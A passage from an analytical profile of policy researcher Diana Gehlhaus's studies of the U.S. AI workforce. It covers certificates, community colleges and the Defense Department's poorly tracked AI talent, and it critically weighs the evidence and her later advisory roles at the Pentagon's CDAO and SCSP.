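Gehlhaus and Pancorbo did find that employers valued one certificate, the Project Management Professional credential, which appeared in 6.3 percent of Product Team postings. Candidates can qualify for its exam through experience instead of a four-year degree. Gehlhaus and Pancorbo concluded that AI certificates could also be useful if employers agreed on what each one proved, and they suggested common standards or accreditation. They thought that until then the certificates would mainly help people who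 already had a degree or a job in the field.

The certificates have since become much more popular. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, found that AI certifications made up nearly 30 percent of all certifications by 2026, about 20 times their share before ChatGPT. That figure measures which certifications workers earn, not whether employers accept them in place of a degree. The company also cited a survey in which more than a third of entry-level openings required AI skills, which better supports Gehlhaus's argument that everyone needs some AI education.

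### The October 2021 plan

In *U.S. AI Workforce* (2021), Gehlhaus, Luke Koslosky, Kayla Goode and Claire Perkins drew on these findings to set three policy goals: more Americans with doctorates in AI, a larger and more diverse supply of other technical workers, and basic AI literacy for everyone. They argued that existing policy for science and technology education would not be enough, because AI teams also need nontechnical staff and AI education should cover bias, governance and ethics.

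They made 27 recommendations, most of them addressed to Congress. The main ones were:

- a White House office, created that year, to coordinate federal and state programs and publish a searchable guide to AI courses, contests and scholarships
- graduate scholarships for U.S. students that could compete with private-sector salaries
- tax credits for employers that train workers in AI or hire from nondegree programs
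- national standards for AI certificates, set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology with industry
- federal hiring for AI jobs on the strength of certificates and past work
- grants for AI teaching in rural and low-income school districts, with shared materials and training for teachers

Several of the smaller proposals were related to Gehlhaus's earlier work. She and her co-authors wanted the Bureau of Labor Statistics to produce an AI career guide similar to the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which she had once contributed to. They also wanted information for parents and school counselors, two of the groups whose influence on teenagers she had studied in her dissertation.

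Only two of the 27 recommendations aimed solely to increase the number of doctorates, where she had found the clearest gap. The rest depended more on expected growth in AI jobs and on the view that people without money or a degree should have a fair chance at them. Those are reasonable grounds for policy, but they need different evidence than a claim of shortage does. For example, a school program might be worthwhile even if employers had all the developers they wanted, as long as students learned something useful.

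The scholarships also might not have produced many more doctorates. Gehlhaus and her colleagues thought money was one reason so few U.S. citizens pursued doctorates. Berkeley's admissions figures suggest that a lack of places was at least as serious an obstacle, in which case scholarships would mostly change who got them. Gehlhaus and her colleagues knew of this problem and asked for a National Academies study of whether more U.S. students were applying than programs could take. That study should have come before a large scholarship program.

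Competition with China gave the plan some of its urgency. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, an August 2021 paper by Zwetsloot, Corrigan, Gehlhaus and others, projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Figures for 2022 from ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, were about 8 percent below the projection for each country, so China's proportional lead was almost exactly as expected, though the steepest projected growth came after 2022. A CSET comparison of AI education, also from 2021, found that American teaching was piecemeal and varied by state. The center's later study of Chinese job postings found that 53 percent of technical AI-related jobs required a bachelor's degree, so many Chinese employers were apparently willing to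 consider people without one.

Gehlhaus defended the plan in a second article for The Hill, *To lead in AI, the US needs a dedicated workforce policy*. She criticized reports of an "AI talent shortage" that didn't define AI talent, and wrote that a four-year degree "shouldn't be a gatekeeper for AI jobs when not all jobs need one". She wrote little about AI's risks in this work beyond calling for "safe and trustworthy" systems and arguing that a more diverse workforce would help build them.

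### Community colleges

Her most developed proposal was to train AI workers at two-year colleges, which admit almost anyone, cost less than universities and enroll many students from groups underrepresented in technical work. In *Training Tomorrow's AI Workforce* (April 2022), Gehlhaus and Koslosky used federal education data to see how many people these colleges were preparing for AI work.

They found hardly any awards in AI itself. Computer and information science accounted for 28,624 of about 937,000 associate's degrees in 2020, or 3 percent. Women earned only 23 percent of the awards in computing and 15 percent of those in engineering technology. In project management, where employers already accepted a credential that didn't require a degree, community and technical colleges nationwide awarded 36 associate's degrees and 171 certificates.

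Gehlhaus and Koslosky blamed uncertain funding, a shortage of qualified teachers, low completion rates and students' weak preparation in mathematics. They also blamed "degree inflation", in which employers require a degree for work that doesn't need one. They argued that a four-year degree could not be essential for every AI job, since about a third of the workers in the 54 occupations, many of whom don't develop AI, didn't have one.

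They recommended that the White House prioritize community colleges and that Congress fund partnerships between colleges and employers, with tax credits for the employers. A federal agency would list AI jobs and the skills each requires, as the government had already done for cybersecurity. States would make it easier for students to transfer credits between two-year and four-year colleges. Colleges would offer short certificates that students could combine into a degree. For students who struggled with the harder courses, Gehlhaus and Koslosky suggested the corequisite support she had studied in Texas, though they acknowledged that its long-term benefits were unclear.

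Some of the partnerships they wanted already existed. Intel supplied 225 hours of AI teaching material and trained instructors, and Amazon provided a free cloud-computing curriculum. But neither program had strong evidence that its students got better jobs, or a good way to track them afterward. Hack.Diversity, a Boston nonprofit that places Black and Hispanic students in technical jobs, had a better record. From 2017 to 2021, more than 80 percent of its participants who sought full-time work received offers. But it chose its participants, so some might have done well anyway.

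Community colleges have since become more involved in AI training. In 2024, Miami Dade College and two partners launched a national consortium with support from the National Science Foundation, and it later received $2 million from Google's charitable arm, according to Insight Into Academia's *Google Backs Community Colleges in New AI Workforce Push*. The consortium resembles what Gehlhaus and Koslosky had in mind, but its growth alone can't show whether employers will hire its graduates for jobs that used to require a bachelor's degree.

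## What did she find about defense talent, and what did she do after CSET?

In the count that Gehlhaus and Mutis published in January 2021, about 371,000 members of Technical Team 1, or 7.8 percent, worked in public administration, which covers federal, state and local government. This was a hint that government employed more technical talent than it knew. Senior defense officials and think tanks were saying at the time that the Pentagon couldn't get the AI workers it needed, often because private companies paid more. Gehlhaus suspected that the Pentagon already had many of these workers but didn't know where they were.

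She tested the idea in a study with two CSET colleagues and two researchers from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) combined census, LinkedIn and federal personnel data with interviews of 31 people in the armed services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They concluded that the Defense Department had an able AI workforce that it failed to identify, value or use. They had good evidence that the department wasted talent, but much weaker evidence of how much it had.

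### How much talent was there?

In the census data, national security agencies employed roughly 3 percent of the country's AI workers under the 2021 definition, more than any other part of public administration. On LinkedIn, four of the ten largest employers of computer and information research scientists belonged to the national security community. But that community included defense contractors, whose staff the Pentagon can't reassign. The Pentagon also had about 770,000 civilian employees, so it would rank high in many occupations simply because of its size.

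To count AI workers directly, the team used records from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. No federal occupation code covered AI specifically, so they chose 12 occupations that seemed to employ AI workers, based on interviews, news reports and job descriptions. They were computer scientists, mathematicians, operations researchers, IT managers, five kinds of engineer, program analysts, contracting staff and purchasing agents. About 157,000 civilians held these jobs in 2020, a fifth of the Defense Department's civilian workforce. That number had grown by 12.1 percent since 2016, compared with 8.4 percent for all the department's civilians, and the number of computer scientists had grown by 28.7 percent.

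Like the count of 14 million, the count of 157,000 includes whole occupations. Gehlhaus and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say how many of those people had AI expertise, yet they wrote that the data didn't support claims that the department lacked it. The data don't refute those claims either, because the Pentagon could have plenty of mechanical engineers and contracting officers and still be very short of people who can build an AI system.

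An Army task force had come closer to a real search by running software over résumés, job descriptions, personnel files and code repositories. It identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 soldiers and civilians. The 12 occupations included roughly 36,000 Army civilians, not counting soldiers, so the occupation count probably overstates how many people had relevant skills, although a keyword search of incomplete files can also miss some. The Marine Corps, which leaves most of its research to the Navy, apparently had only two civilian research scientists with AI expertise.

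Every interviewee the team asked agreed that the department had more AI talent than it realized. This is weak evidence, because the team found its interviewees through existing contacts and referrals, and people who already work on AI in the military are likely to think their leaders overlook AI talent.

### Why the services couldn't find their experts

The interviews were better suited to explaining why talent went unused. One reason among civilians was that reclassifying a billet, the military's term for a position, took so long that managers often filled whichever one was vacant and then gave the new employee different work. Some civilians with AI skills didn't know their official occupation, and people who needed an AI specialist mostly had to ask around to find one.

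For service members, the main obstacle was the promotion system. Officers change assignments every two or three years and need operational experience to advance, which leaves little time to build or maintain technical expertise. Many enlisted members had learned to code before joining or in their own time, but officers got priority for the few assignments that used such skills. The Army sent people to Carnegie Mellon University for master's degrees in data science, but its deadline for approving candidates fell after the university's application deadline, and it was unclear whether graduates would keep getting assignments that used the degree.

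Progress depended heavily on a few well-placed enthusiasts, whom the researchers called "rock stars", and on sympathetic senior leaders who soon moved to other posts. Middle managers had little incentive to take a risk on AI. Some specialists struggled to get software licenses or usable data. Several interviewees thought it was pointless to talk about an AI workforce unless the formal requirements for new equipment included AI, because otherwise there would be no funding.

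Gehlhaus and colleagues made 15 recommendations for using existing staff better, leaving recruitment aside. The main ones were:

- an AI workforce strategy for each service
- searchable databases in which civilians could list their skills, projects and code
- more places for enlisted members in software units, industry exchanges and AI courses
- technical career paths that could lead to the rank of general or admiral
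- AI training for senior leaders, middle managers and the people who buy equipment
- standard codes for AI roles that would work across all the services

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for new military career fields in software, data science and AI. Gehlhaus and her co-authors preferred to let each service organize its own specialists, because the services have different missions and manage people differently. The standard codes would then let the department count specialists across all the services. The codes would follow six categories from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's coordinating office for AI. These categories separated, for example, people who create AI from people who use it.

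This compromise was sensible in theory, but it relied on codes that the services already had and rarely used. Many interviewees liked the six categories, but none had thought about how the categories would work in their own service. Unless the services agreed on who belonged in each category, the codes would have given the Pentagon a total made up of counts that each service defined differently.

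Gehlhaus returned to the need for coordination in *To Get Better at AI, Get Better at Finding AI Talent*, an article for the defense policy publication Defense One in late 2021 or early 2022. She argued that the services should coordinate both their goals and how they develop people who could advance the use of AI. In the report, aligning the services had been the last of four steps, after identifying talent, experimenting with new arrangements and adopting the ones that worked.

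### Advising the Pentagon

In 2022 the Defense Department folded the JAIC into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and Gehlhaus later became the office's Senior Advisor for Talent. She held the post under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and certain other organizations for a limited time. Because she was on detail, she remained attached to CSET while she worked for the Pentagon. (The alumni page at CSET calls the agreement "Interdepartmental", which appears to be a slip.)

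She was in the post by October 2023 and had left it by July 2024. She probably started no earlier than the end of 2022, because she was a CSET research fellow while researching her next defense report, and its interviews ran from October to December 2022.

In *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (2023), Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner widened the subject from AI to the "digital workforce", which also covers data, analytics and software. This matched the department's own planning. They spoke with more than 25 people from 16 organizations, this time including the Coast Guard, but did not count workers again. They found that the services differed more than before in how they identified and managed digital talent, and that several plans from 2021 had stalled.

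| Service | Approach in the 2021 report | Position in the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Planned to test coding skills and record them on personnel files | New skill codes in operations research; considering a technical career track |
| Army | Searched personnel files by software | New skill codes; considering a technology specialty for warrant officers |
| Navy | Tracked graduates in operations research | Still used those codes; new robotics specialty for at most a few hundred enlisted sailors |
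| Marine Corps | Drafted a plan for AI-related occupation codes | Plans for an AI career field on hold for more than two years |
| Space Force | Relied on personal connections | Paused a move toward assigning people by skill |

The services had made some progress. The Navy had eight AI task forces, the Army had a Data Warfare Company, and more courses were available to ordinary service members. Officers could record their digital skills on the websites that matched them to assignments. But these efforts didn't form a common system. The Office of Personnel Management had created an occupation for data scientists in 2021, but interviewees reported that few organizations used it. The services agreed that everyone needed basic "fluency", but the Army meant fluency with data, while the Space Force meant a broader "digital fluency".

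New career fields also had to compete with old ones for positions, or billets. The services didn't expect to grow, so every billet for a data specialist would have to come from another community. Interviewees called the resulting resistance "billet anxiety". Even the Navy's small robotics specialty had met opposition.

Some of the hidden talent was leaving, which was the most serious problem for the 2021 argument. Interviewees described several promising junior officers who had quit or were about to, and one interviewee complained that "the best people are getting out in a year". Another said internal surveys showed that people stayed for the quality of the work, not the money. In one specialty, poor access to data and computing was a major reason for wanting to leave. Some staff had waited months for a laptop that could connect to the network.

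These accounts fit Gehlhaus's view that pay was not the Pentagon's only problem. They are anecdotes, though, and asking people why they stayed can't show why others left. If the accounts are typical, finding hidden experts would help only briefly unless the services also gave those experts useful work and a chance of promotion.

### How independent was the follow-up?

The 2023 report disclosed Gehlhaus's CDAO post in an author note near the end. According to the note, she had done the research as a CSET fellow, and the views were not necessarily those of the CDAO or the Defense Department. The 2021 report came out before the CDAO existed, so the same conflict didn't arise.

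The disclosure was proper, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that, when the follow-up appeared, she was advising an office that stood to gain influence from the follow-up's call for more coordination at the top of the department. The interviewers had told participants that the study would provide recommendations to the CDAO, and had asked them whether they were working with it on talent. The published report contains no formal list of recommendations and very little about how well the CDAO was doing.

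The report's findings about the services are often harsh, and there is no sign that she softened them. This makes the report fairly credible on the services' problems, especially where it repeats complaints from 2021, but it is a poor guide to the CDAO's own performance.

Between November 2022 and October 2023, CSET also published a study by Gehlhaus of competition for technical talent. It examined the conventional view that the defense community struggles to attract highly mobile technical workers. The 2021 report had mostly set that issue aside to focus on existing staff. This study, too, may have come out while she held her CDAO post.

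The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided a more independent check in December 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found that the Defense Department couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. The department therefore couldn't assess that workforce properly or forecast its needs. GAO made three recommendations, including one to set a timeline for finishing the definition of the AI workforce.

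This strongly supports Gehlhaus's claim about poor tracking. It also shows why her larger claim was hard to verify, since the department couldn't count its AI workers. The CDAO had existed for about a year and a half by then, but the Pentagon still lacked the basic definition that she and her co-authors had asked each service to write in 2021.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

By July 2024 Gehlhaus was Director for Economy at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), according to speaker biographies from the U.S. National Academies. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded SCSP in 2021 to recommend ways for the United States to stay competitive in AI and other emerging technologies.

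Her new job took her back to national education and labor policy. In *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable*, a set of slides for a workshop that month, Gehlhaus (2024) proposed an updated version of the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. She noted that only 28 percent of workers with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics worked in those fields in 2019, and called this a leak in the talent pipeline. The figure could equally be a sign that the country had enough such graduates and that many found better work elsewhere. She acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether there was a shortage.

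Some of her proposals continued her CSET work on community colleges, short credentials and hiring by skill. She also presented SCSP's plans for a national commission on AI and the future of work, an online marketplace for talent, and AI in every classroom from kindergarten through college by 2030.

Immigration was more prominent than in her October 2021 plan, which focused on training Americans. SCSP wanted to change green card quotas and raise the caps on H-1B and O-1 visas for skilled workers, although the O-1 has no annual cap. Gehlhaus argued that the government could screen out high-risk applicants without greatly reducing the flow of talent, and noted that visa restrictions introduced in 2020 had affected fewer than 2 percent of applicants.

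She appears to have left SCSP since then. An August 2026 copy of its staff page, *Who We Are*, doesn't list her. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) gives her SCSP title, but it records the 2024 workshop, so it doesn't show she was still there in 2025. Where she went next is unclear.
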